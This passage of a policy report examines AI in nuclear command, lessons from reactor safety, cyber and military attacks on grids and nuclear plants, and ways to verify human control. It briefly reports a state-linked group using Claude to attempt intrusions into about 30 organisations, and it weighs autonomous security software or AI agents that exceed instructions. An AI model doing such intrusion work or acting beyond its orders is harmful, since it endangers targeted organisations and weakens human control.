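However, the operators were responding sensibly to a misleading display. In 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

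After the Three Mile Island accident, the American industry kept operators in control and gave them better instruments, realistic simulators and procedures based on the reactor's condition, so that a crew can cool the core before it knows what has broken. Companies also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share operating experience, and the institute helped develop NIVA. If someone at Three Mile Island had thought to look for similar incidents, a search tool might have found the one at Davis-Besse in seconds.

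### What the civil record can say about weapons

The civil regulators have not claimed that their principles apply to weapons. The American, British and Canadian paper deals with nuclear facilities and materials. The IAEA suggests its advice could help in other areas of nuclear science, but its examples are fusion and medicine. Lin's criteria for nuclear command, described earlier, come closer to a comparison, since one is whether companies already use AI for something similar. Any broader comparison is an argument by analogy, which none of the regulators has endorsed.

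| | Power reactors | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Shut down and keep cooling | Do not fire, but keep the ability to retaliate |
| Testing | Regular equipment tests and many real shutdowns | Exercises, simulations and false alarms, but no real attacks |
| Regulation | An outside agency can refuse a licence | Warning and launch software needs no comparable licence |
| Secrecy | Many incident reports are public | Failures may stay secret for decades |
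| Adversaries | Mostly accidents, with some risk of attack | An enemy would try to deceive or disable the system |
| Time | Designers try to avoid the need for quick human action | A president may have seven minutes or less |

The nuclear energy industry's engineering principles carry over to weapons best. Common-cause failure is as dangerous in missile warning as in a reactor, so one program should not interpret both the satellite and the radar data. It is also useful to ask, as the regulators do, whether anyone can check an output in time. A program that advised a president during an attack would count as Level 2 on the NRC's scale, because a person would decide. But if nobody could check the advice before the deadline, the president would depend on the program almost as much as if it were making the decision.

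The NRC's levels alone would be a poor guide to the danger of a launch system. If Perimeter's automatic mode runs on fixed rules, it would be at Level 0, the same level as a reactor's automatic shutdown. Its danger comes from what it does, which the NRC's levels do not measure.

Limiting the AI's output would also be much harder in nuclear command. Engineers can confine a pump to safe speeds, but an order to launch has no safe range. A fixed device could block the order unless other evidence confirmed the attack, but it would then depend on the warning sensors, which an enemy might deceive. Reactors also face deliberate attacks, but their instruments mostly have to detect physical faults, which do not adapt to the safety system.

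The civil nuclear industry also has the advantage of public incident reporting. A reactor operator in Britain can learn from an incident in Ohio, whereas a warning officer will rarely hear about a false alarm in another country. Armed forces could copy this reporting only in part, because details that would help a warning officer could also help an attacker.

### Which action the machine takes

Someone who favours automated retaliation could draw the opposite lesson from reactor safety. Britain's safety principles expect protection to start automatically and work without human help in any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, which is roughly the flight time of a missile from Russia to the United States. They could argue that if half an hour is too short to rely on people in a power station, seven minutes is too short in a nuclear attack.

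Reactors automate shutdown, which makes them safe and can be reversed, whereas automated nuclear retaliation could not be undone. An unnecessary shutdown puts some strain on the equipment and costs about $1.2 million a day for a large reactor if electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour, but the operators can then start the reactor again.

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *F* the harm from acting on a false alarm, and *M* the extra harm from failing to act on a real one. Acting makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

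| Invented example | Cost of acting on a false alarm | Cost of not acting on a real one | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a reactor | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Launching silo missiles, with submarines in reserve | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
| Launching, with no forces that would survive | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

In the earlier example of a single sensor in peacetime, an alarm had a 1% chance of being real. That would be more than enough to justify shutting down a reactor, but far too low to justify a launch. Even in a crisis, when the alarm had a 91% chance of being real, the country with submarines would not have enough certainty to launch. The country whose forces could not survive an attack would, if its leaders valued those forces as highly as avoiding a mistaken nuclear war. These figures are invented, but a launch would require more certainty than a reactor shutdown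 unless a false launch did little harm or waiting were catastrophic.

This also explains why Three Mile Island is a weak argument for automatic launch. The operators did harm by interrupting the safe action. In a false missile alarm, the safe action is to wait, so a person who interrupts an automatic launch prevents harm. The closest military equivalent to the operators' mistake would be a leader overriding every safeguard to fire.

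Reactor designers also deal with short deadlines by building equipment that gives operators more time, rather than by speeding up decisions. Some newer reactors can cool themselves for three days using gravity and natural circulation, without operators or outside power. Submarines similarly give a nuclear-armed state more time to decide.

Automation designed for safety can be dangerous when its designers' assumptions about an emergency are wrong. At Fukushima in 2011, valves in one reactor's emergency cooling system closed automatically when their control circuits lost power. Engineers had intended this as a precaution against leaks, but it cut off cooling that the reactor badly needed.

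Nuclear weapons already have some automatic protection like that used in civil nuclear energy. Many American weapons have locks that keep them from working unless someone enters the right code. A government could extend the idea with software that blocked a launch order when the warning sensors disagreed. But an enemy who learned how to make the sensors disagree could stop the country from retaliating, at least until someone lifted the block.

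## Could attacks on power systems and reactors set off a nuclear crisis?

An attack on a power grid or a reactor could cause a nuclear crisis in two ways. It could cut the electricity or data links that nuclear command needs, making the victim fear losing the ability to retaliate. It could also endanger so many civilians that the victim's leaders consider a nuclear response. Hackers and armies have attacked power systems and nuclear sites many times since 2015. No government has responded with a nuclear weapon, but most of the victims had no nuclear weapons.

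### Bases on the civilian grid

American military bases get nearly all their electricity from the civilian grid. *The Hidden Security Challenge* (Santos, 2026), based on 26 interviews with defence, energy and government specialists, reports that bases tend to assume their backup generators will work. Staff seldom check them, and some missions have no working backup. The paper uses Michigan, which has no missile silos, as a case study, so its findings may overstate the problem at nuclear sites.

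Even so, nuclear forces use the grid. When a winter storm hit in early 2021, part of the missile field at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota lost power and ran on backup generators, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Generators work only as long as they have fuel, and an enemy who attacked the grid might also attack fuel pipelines. Air Force policy from 2016 was that bases should be able to power their most important facilities for at least seven days without the grid. By 2021, planners were thinking about outages of weeks or even months, according to a former energy adviser to the service.

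The armed forces test their backup power by disconnecting whole bases from the grid. MIT News reports that a team from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has done this at 33 installations, for up to 15 hours at a time. A test of that length can reveal a broken generator, but not a fuel shortage in the second week of an outage. Congress wants power for critical missions to be available 99.9% of the time by 2030. That target allows almost nine hours a year without power, and a base could meet it even if all of those hours came during a crisis.

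The United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons during a blackout. Submarines at sea and command aircraft in flight make their own electricity, and missile silos have batteries and generators. Ground radars, headquarters and communication lines depend more on outside power, so a long blackout would probably weaken the country's warning of an attack before it weakened its ability to retaliate.

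### What the doctrines allow

*Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the Foreign Ministry's official English text of Russia's doctrine, lists five conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons. One is enemy action "affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure", if losing them "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The clause does not require the attack to be nuclear or even physical, so a cyberattack could qualify.

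A blackout in a Russian city would meet that condition only if it also affected the nuclear forces. The doctrine mentions attacks on "environmentally hazardous facilities", which presumably include nuclear power stations, but only in a list of military risks that deterrence should counter. An attack on a reactor is therefore not by itself one of the five conditions.

American policy is broader. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* says the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples are attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or partners, and attacks on American or allied "nuclear forces, their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture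 Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* took this to cover a crippling cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid, although the policy statement names neither.

The 2018 policy still applies. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new formal review and thought the existing policy "very good" (*US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026). *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that Colby and Admiral Correll of Strategic Command confirmed in August that the policy would not change, though a separate strategy review is likely to recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes.

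Under the American text, an attack on an ally's power grid could justify a nuclear response even if every nuclear system kept working. The Russian clause is narrower but may be more dangerous in a crisis, because Russian leaders would have to judge, with some of their systems down, whether an attack threatened their ability to retaliate. Both texts permit nuclear use but do not commit either government to it, and both governments say they want to keep adversaries uncertain. That uncertainty may discourage attacks, but a hacker cannot know which substation or cable could bring a nuclear response if attacked. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so its stated policy would not allow a nuclear response to a blackout.

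### How an intrusion could escalate

In 2026, American and Chinese specialists from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing warned of a chain reaction between automated systems. According to BOL News, they fear that one country's defensive AI system could respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before officials had worked out what happened. The invented case below shows how this might happen between two nuclear-armed countries already close to war.

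1. The rival's spies break into the network of a private company that carries data for much of the region. They are looking for information about troop movements. One of the company's lines also serves a missile-warning radar, which the spies don't know.
2. The defender's security software detects the intrusion and disconnects part of the network within seconds. Nobody approves this, because waiting would give the intruders time to spread. The software has worked as intended.
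3. The warning centre stops receiving data from the radar. Its satellites still work, but it can no longer check them against a second kind of sensor.
4. Officers learn that the rival has been inside the network. Nobody has told them that their own software cut the line, so it looks as if the rival has blinded the radar, as an attacker might do just before launching missiles.
5. The defender's leaders send bombers into the air and submarines to sea to protect them. The rival's leaders ordered only espionage, so they see no innocent reason for this and put their own forces on alert.
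6. The defender takes the rival's alert as confirmation. If a satellite now mistakes sunlight for a missile, no radar data will contradict it.

The misunderstanding in step 4 adds the most to the danger. Suppose officers first put the chance that the intrusion is preparation for a strike at 2%. They think an attacker would cut off the radar half the time, while a spy would do so by accident only 2% of the time. If the radar data then disappear, their estimate of the chance of a strike rises to 34% under Bayes' rule.

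But if the security software cuts this line in 40% of ordinary espionage cases, officers who know that should raise their estimate only to about 2.5%. A government could therefore remove much of the danger, without the rival's cooperation, by alerting its warning centre immediately when its own software disconnects something.

Accidental faults can also cut off contact with nuclear forces. In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for just under an hour, and the Air Force traced the problem to faulty hardware. This happened in peacetime and caused no crisis. During a confrontation with Russia, officers who had just heard about an intrusion might have found it harder to believe that a hardware fault was the cause.

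Espionage is hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack because an intruder often needs the same access for both. In February 2024, American agencies and several allies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, communications, transport and water organisations. The targets had little value for ordinary espionage, which is partly why the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied involvement. Investigators had months to reach that conclusion, while the officers in step 4 would have minutes. This is one reason specialists in the Brookings dialogue want a dedicated hotline and human authorisation for cyberattacks on nuclear command.

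### What AI changes in cyberattack and defence

AI has sped up both finding and fixing software flaws. BOL News reports that in 2026 American researchers used AI to find a security flaw in WeChat, a messaging app with more than 800 million users in China. The case suggests that widely used commercial software still contains flaws that AI can find, but it is weak evidence about power stations, which use different equipment.

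In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case closer to the spying in step 1, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude's output sometimes listed supposedly stolen passwords that did not work. Models have become considerably more capable since then.

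AI has also helped defenders. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest that ended in August 2025. Automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

AI may help attackers of power grids sooner than it helps defenders. AI can write a software fix in an hour, but a utility may have to test it and wait for a maintenance shutdown before installing it on equipment that runs day and night. Until then, the utility has a strong reason to let software disconnect intruders without waiting for a person, which is step 2 of the invented case. AI could also make step 1 more common, because a spy agency that can search hundreds of networks at once is more likely to unknowingly enter one that serves a nuclear system.

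### Attacks on grids and nuclear sites so far

The first confirmed power cut caused by hackers came in December 2015, when about 225,000 Ukrainian customers lost electricity for up to six hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The malware in the second attack sent commands to grid equipment automatically, but it followed instructions written in advance, and neither attack is known to have used AI. Russian missiles and drones have damaged Ukraine's grid far more since October 2022 than hackers ever have.

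Russian troops have occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine since March 2022. None of its six reactors is running, but the pumps that cool the fuel still need electricity. On 8 November 2026, the plant lost its only working outside line for several hours, according to Fakti.bg's *IAEA* (2026). By 27 November, it was relying on emergency generators for the 28th time in the war, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) reports that an earlier 18-day outage ended in September after the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, arranged a local ceasefire so that crews could clear mines and repair the line.

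The generators have worked each time so far. If each outage carried a 1% chance that all the generators would fail, the chance of at least one such failure in 28 outages would be about 25%. The danger is lower than at a plant that has just shut down, because the fuel has been cooling for years and engineers would have much longer to restore power.

In Iran, the main targets were uranium enrichment plants, which contain no reactor and so cannot melt down. The Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 destroyed the above-ground plant at Natanz and at least badly damaged the underground one, according to Reuters' *IAEA Disputes Iran Claim Nuclear Site Was Struck* (2026). When war resumed in February 2026, the IAEA at first saw no sign of new damage to nuclear sites. Satellite images then showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant, but the agency expected no release of radiation,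 according to Mediafax's *AIEA confirmă atacurile asupra centralei nucleare din Natanz*.

The bombing also left inspectors with less information. The Associated Press article *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the IAEA had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. Nobody outside Iran can therefore say with confidence whether the country is moving towards a bomb, and its enemies may strike again on weak evidence.

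The nuclear power station at Bushehr was a greater worry because it was running. In March, Iran told the IAEA that a projectile had hit the plant's grounds without causing damage or injuries. Russia, which built the plant and has specialists there, protested that the strike had landed metres from the reactor unit, according to the Greek outlet Liberal.gr. Report.az's *IAEA* (2026) says that in April the IAEA confirmed from satellite images that one strike had landed 75 metres from the edge of the site. In July, IAEA head Grossi said the agency had not observed or confirmed any direct attack on the plant, according to Today.az's *IAEA* (2026). Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026) reports that later that month Iran accused the United States of striking Darkhovin, a nuclear power station under construction.

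Agahi describes how the American military used AI to choose targets in the 2026 war, but none of these accounts links AI to the strikes on or near nuclear sites. The strikes near Bushehr were the most likely to widen the war, because killing Russian specialists or spreading radiation could have brought Russia into the crisis.

### Safety principles and the missing paragraph

In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Grossi set out seven "indispensable pillars" of nuclear safety in war:

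- Nobody should damage reactors, fuel ponds or waste stores.
- Safety and security equipment should keep working.
- Staff should be able to do their jobs without undue pressure.
- Every site should have a secure power supply from the grid.
- Supplies and transport should continue.
- Radiation monitoring and emergency plans should work.
- Plants should be able to communicate reliably with their regulator.

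Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has repeatedly lost off-site power. In March 2026 the IAEA could not reach Iran's nuclear regulators, which left outsiders largely dependent on satellite images.

Grossi added five principles for Zaporizhzhia in May 2023. Under the first four, nobody should attack the plant or fire from it, use it to store heavy weapons or house troops who could attack from it, endanger its outside power, or sabotage its essential systems. The fifth forbids any action that undermines the other four. The pillars and principles are not legally binding, although some repeat existing duties under the law of war.

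The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave governments a chance to endorse them. The first draft of its final document noted "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States objected. The next version, circulated on 13 May, expressed concern about attacks on any peaceful nuclear facility and named no country, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Some governments complained that this version also left out cybersecurity, which the failed 2022 document had covered.

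References to Ukraine were cut next from the draft document of the 2026 NPT Review Conference. The draft of 21 May dropped a paragraph of "grave concern" about Ukraine's nuclear facilities but still recalled the five principles for Zaporizhzhia (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). The paragraph recalling those principles was gone by the next day, apparently because Russia objected (Flatoff and Kimball 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*), and the seven pillars were cut with it (Sethi and Samudra 2026, *The NPT’s Ownership Crisis*). Russia had blocked the 2022 document over Zaporizhzhia, so the conference president had good reason to think it might do so again.

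Elbahtimy found that one of the same drafts, dated 21 May, dropped the language on human control of nuclear weapons. Sethi and Samudra report that Russia had called this language unnecessary, and they conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. That conclusion goes beyond their evidence, since Russia is the only government they name as objecting.

### Reactors for data centres and bases

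AI data centres compete with military bases for electricity. Santos's interviewees named rising demand as the main strain on the grid, and *Electricity demand is rising* (Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian, 2026) points out that civilians and the armed forces depend on the same network. One solution is to give a base or data centre its own reactor. A presidential order of May 2025 told the US Army to have one running at a domestic base by September 2028. It also told the Energy Department to classify AI data centres at its sites, where appropriate, as critical defence facilities, and the reactors that power them as defence-critical infrastructure.

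A reactor on a base would remove one source of confusion about an attacker's intent. If an enemy damaged the public grid, the victim could not easily tell whether the aim was to cause civilian hardship or to blind a command centre. Cutting off power to a base with its own reactor would usually require an attack on the base itself. That is a harder decision for an attacker, but the victim would also be more likely to see such an attack as the start of a major war.

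Most bases with nuclear forces are already targets, so a small reactor would add little to an enemy's reasons for attacking them. Commercial reactors are more likely to become new targets. If a commercial reactor powers a data centre that runs an army's strike-planning software, an enemy has a military reason to cut off that power, which it would not have if the reactor supplied only homes.

The law of war could make this worse. The 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions generally forbids attacks on nuclear power stations that could release dangerous amounts of radiation. But a station can lose this special protection if it gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. A reactor built to power a military base might well meet the first condition, but one that mainly supplied commercial data centres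 probably would not unless military work used a large share of its electricity. Russia and China are parties to the protocol, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

### How much restraint so far proves

Sceptics can argue that the doctrines are much more alarming than the history of actual attacks. The most relevant cases are attacks on states that had nuclear weapons.

| Attack | Effect | Shown role of AI | Victim nuclear-armed? |
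|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of Ukraine's grid, 2015 and 2016 | Power cuts lasting hours | None | No |
| Occupation of Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | 28 losses of outside power | None | No |
| Strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, 2025 and 2026 | Enrichment plants destroyed or damaged | Used in American targeting in 2026, with no shown link to these sites | No |
| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | Access to American networks, no known disruption | None | Yes |
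| Ukrainian strike on a Russian warning radar, 2024 | Radar damaged | None | Yes |
| Ukrainian strikes on Russian bombers, 2025 | Aircraft destroyed and damaged | Some drones could use AI if they lost their signal, according to Ukraine | Yes |

The two Ukrainian strikes are the best evidence for the sceptics. In May 2024, drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. In June 2025, drones launched from trucks hit nuclear-capable bombers at several air bases. Both attacks arguably fit the clause in Russia's nuclear doctrine about disrupting its nuclear response, but Russia responded with conventional weapons. The clause was already in the 2020 version of the doctrine in nearly the same words.

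In another example, from May 2025, Indian missiles hit an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire later the same day. That outcome fits the sceptical view, but the ceasefire may have come so quickly because leaders and foreign governments feared what would happen next.

Leaders have strong reasons for restraint, since a nuclear response would risk their own destruction and engineers can usually repair a grid. After the Ukrainian strikes, Russia also still had other radars and most of its nuclear forces, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Past attacks are good evidence that a nuclear-armed state can absorb an attack on part of its infrastructure, but weaker evidence about a crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which one loses much of its warning data. A country with only a few radars and a small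 arsenal would have the least time to find out whether the cause was a spy, a fault or its own security software.

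## What would a stronger rule require, and could compliance be checked?

The narrowest promise of human control would have allowed the mistaken launch in the earlier invented case, where software ignored a working radar and left waiting off the leader's list of options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. Specialists have proposed several, and the invented case helps show what each would change.

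### What each proposal would change

The simplest proposal is a binding ban on letting a machine make the launch decision. It would outlaw the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin want for the United States, and Perimeter's too if Khalin is right that it has one. It would not have stopped the invented launch, because a leader made that decision. Many governments also doubt that a treaty is possible. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that at UN talks on military AI in Geneva in 2026, many participants said people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now, according to the South China Morning Post. He suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds that scientists would define.

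Limits on AI in warning and advice would go further. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) called for a prompt moratorium on putting "high-risk" AI models into nuclear command. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls a complete ban on AI there "unrealistic" and wants China and the United States to consider its benefits, in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). France, Britain and the United States also pointed to its benefits, saying they could not support resolution 80/23 because it did not reflect what AI could do for nuclear command, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

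Sun instead proposes dividing nuclear operations into steps, assessing the risks of each one and agreeing on red lines. One red line might require that officers always see data from at least one sensor without any AI filtering it first. Under that rule, the officers in the invented case would have seen that the radar detected nothing. The rules could still allow software that predicts equipment failures.

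*Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, from the international scientists' network Pugwash, warns that verifying AI's output could use up any time the AI saves. On Blair's schedule, an instant assessment would save about three minutes. If officers spent two of them looking at unfiltered data, the president would gain only one.

Resolution 80/23 asked states to publish national policies. These would help with the "limited clarity" about national positions that SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) describes, but they would not directly change any system. Mennesson and Harjani report that Pakistan complained the resolution overlooked differences in how states manage their nuclear command and how much they disclose. That worry is reasonable for a country with a small arsenal, since an enemy could learn from a detailed policy where to attack.

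More decision time would have done the most to prevent the hypothetical launch, because the leader acted to save silo missiles before a deadline. A government could remove the deadline by planning to ride out an attack, or make a quick launch impossible by storing warheads away from the missiles. In 1991, without a treaty, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced similar steps. The Nobel Laureates Assembly, a gathering of prizewinners and nuclear experts, proposed ways to preserve decision time at its 2025 meeting in Chicago, according to the European Leadership Network.

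The main objection to removing warheads from missiles is that the missiles cannot deter anyone until the warheads are refitted, which takes time. If two rivals started refitting warheads during a crisis, each might fear that the other would finish first and strike. This is less of a problem for a country with submarines at sea, because it could leave its silo missiles disarmed until the crisis was over.

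### Fail-safe reviews

Of the proposals, self-inspection by each country needs the least cooperation between rivals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that its nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal, argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind older reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

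The idea has American precedents. A commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, reviewed US nuclear safeguards in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. The idea also has some Chinese support. In February 2026 the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank, and four other organisations backed fail-safe measures in the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use*.

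A thorough review of AI could trace one warning from the sensors to the leader and list every program that changes it. The reviewers would then feed each program bad data during an exercise and see whether the officers noticed. They would also have to examine intelligence software outside the formal nuclear command system. In the invented case, such a review would have had a good chance of finding that the planning program gave waiting a score of zero.

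Government control and fast-changing software could make the reviews much less useful. A government chooses the reviewers and can suppress their findings, so the reviews might have little independence in a country without a strong parliament or press. Suppliers release new AI models every few months, so a review held every five years would mostly describe programs no longer in use. A major update would have to trigger a new check, as retraining a model does in civil nuclear regulation.

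### What the American and Chinese specialists recommend

Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, with 14 rounds by June 2026. In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published their own recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

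Sisson proposes that only humans be authorized to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was deliberate. Jiang proposes barring AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

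Both would apparently still allow a general to order an AI system to disable an enemy's warning radar. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, suggests a stricter pledge in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays led by Sisson. The two countries would promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command at all. Kahl's version is better for preventing nuclear war, since a disabled radar is just as frightening when a human gave the order. But an armed force that plans to attack an enemy's communications early in a war would find it harder to accept.

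Sisson's word "initiate" also needs a more precise definition. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a telephone company, and an AI agent then gets into a connected network on its own, one that serves a missile-warning radar. A human initiated the operation but did not choose that target. The rule could require a person to approve each new network, but this would give up much of the speed that makes AI attractive to attackers.

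Each country could also give the other a list of networks to avoid, but the list would reveal where its nuclear communications run. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. Satellites can photograph most of those buildings anyway, so these lists reveal much less than a list of networks would.

Jiang's second recommendation is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. He admits in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that defining the term in practice will take more research on real military systems. A good starting point is the Pugwash workshop, whose participants, like the European Leadership Network, wanted leaders to have the authority and time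 to reject AI's advice. The participants also wanted leaders to have independent assessments. Negotiators could turn both conditions into tests, such as a minimum number of minutes for the decision and a second assessment by officers who have not seen the first. Neither side would have to reveal how its systems work to agree on the tests.

His third is a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel, but it will only help if both sides answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. She expects them to stay silent until their top leaders agree on a response, which could take days.

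Officials could reduce that delay by writing standard messages in advance and allowing duty officers to send them. American and Russian centres have exchanged routine arms control notices in this way since 1988. Kahl also wants agreed ways to check that voice and text messages are authentic, because a deepfake on a crisis line could do more harm than no message at all.

An attacker could use the hotline to lie. In the earlier example, the loss of radar data during an intrusion raised officers' estimate of the chance of a coming strike to 34%. Suppose a government not planning a strike would call to explain 80% of the time, and an attacker would make the same call 40% of the time. The call would then lower the estimate only to about 20%. If the caller also explained how to find and remove the intruding software, which an attacker would do only 5% of the time, the estimate would fall to about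 3%. The most reassuring message would therefore be one that requires the sender to give something up, in this case its access to the network.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings as well as a crisis line. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. The precedent is mixed because China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

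### Why missiles are easier to count than programs

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. Each could also watch the other with satellites, since silos, submarines and bomber bases are large and take years to build. During an inspection, the inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened its front and put covers over the warheads. The inspectors then counted the covered objects without learning how the warheads worked.

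Nothing similar works for software, because a computer that runs a fixed-rule warning program looks the same as one that runs a neural network, and an operator can switch from one to the other in minutes. Outsiders also cannot learn much from watching the system operate, because a launch message has the same format whether an officer or a program sent it. According to Kahl, civilian and military networks may also contain the same AI software, and a satellite or drone that uses AI is extremely hard to tell apart from one that does not.

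Illegal software would also be harder to find than illegal missiles, because a country needs far less of it to cheat. Suppose a country has 500 possible hiding places and needs 50 illegal missiles, each in a different place, to gain a real advantage. If inspectors visit 18 places at random, they have about an 85% chance of finding at least one missile. But a single forbidden program on one of 500 computers could be enough to automate a launch. Inspectors who checked 18 computers at random would have a 3.6% chance of reaching the right one, and they would still have to recognise the program.

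### Six ways of checking

Governments could still check parts of a promise. The options differ in what they would show and what they would give away.

| Measure | What it would reveal | What secret it could expose | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Which steps people are supposed to control | Little, unless it is detailed | Leave out a system |
| Demonstration of procedure | That crews can operate with human approval | Timing, staffing and handling of codes | Use a different mode afterwards |
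| Hardware separation | That a program has no direct connection to launch equipment | Layout and weak points of the network | Add a hidden connection later |
| Logs | What the software did and who approved it | Past alarms, sensor limits and reaction times | Record false entries or keep a second system |
| Expert exchange | How the other side tests systems and thinks about failure | Test methods that hint at weaknesses | Send people who know little |
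| Inspection | What is installed on the day | Potentially the software itself | Change the software before or after the visit |

Declarations are more useful when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. A leaked manual or a defector could contradict a claim that two officers examine unfiltered radar data before every assessment, whereas a claim that "people remain in control" would be hard to disprove. The Russian documents behind Danwatch's report on the Kosvinsky bunker show that even nuclear secrets can leak in large quantities.

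**Demonstrations** could use simulated data and a training room to protect real procedures. A government might invite foreign officers to watch its crews handle several false warnings. Kahl's proposal is more modest. Each side would announce military exercises that use AI and later share the safety lessons. A demonstration can prove that the human procedure exists and that crews have practised it, but not that there is no automatic mode.

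Hardware separation is the easiest technical safeguard to inspect. Engineers could require a mechanical switch between the computers and the launch circuit, or a link that carries data in only one direction, and inspectors could check for either by tracing the cables. This would work well for a system like Perimeter, where the worry is that a computer can send the launch order. It would not stop a program from misleading a president, because that program only has to display information on a screen. Sun adds that many missiles, bombers and satellites serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so separating those functions may be impractical or even counterproductive.

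**Logs** would record errors and approvals. Sun suggests an error log that sorts failures by type and effect, and regular reports on decisions that differed sharply from what people expected. To guard against later editing, a computer can give each entry a short mathematical fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it, so changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint. A government could give its rival the latest fingerprint each month without revealing the log's contents, and open the relevant part only after an incident. The rival could then check that nobody had altered the log since the fingerprint was handed over, but not that it was accurate or complete in the first place. An accurate log would also help the government detect the kind of empty supervision that Hawley saw in Patriot units, because it would reveal a long series of approvals given within two seconds.

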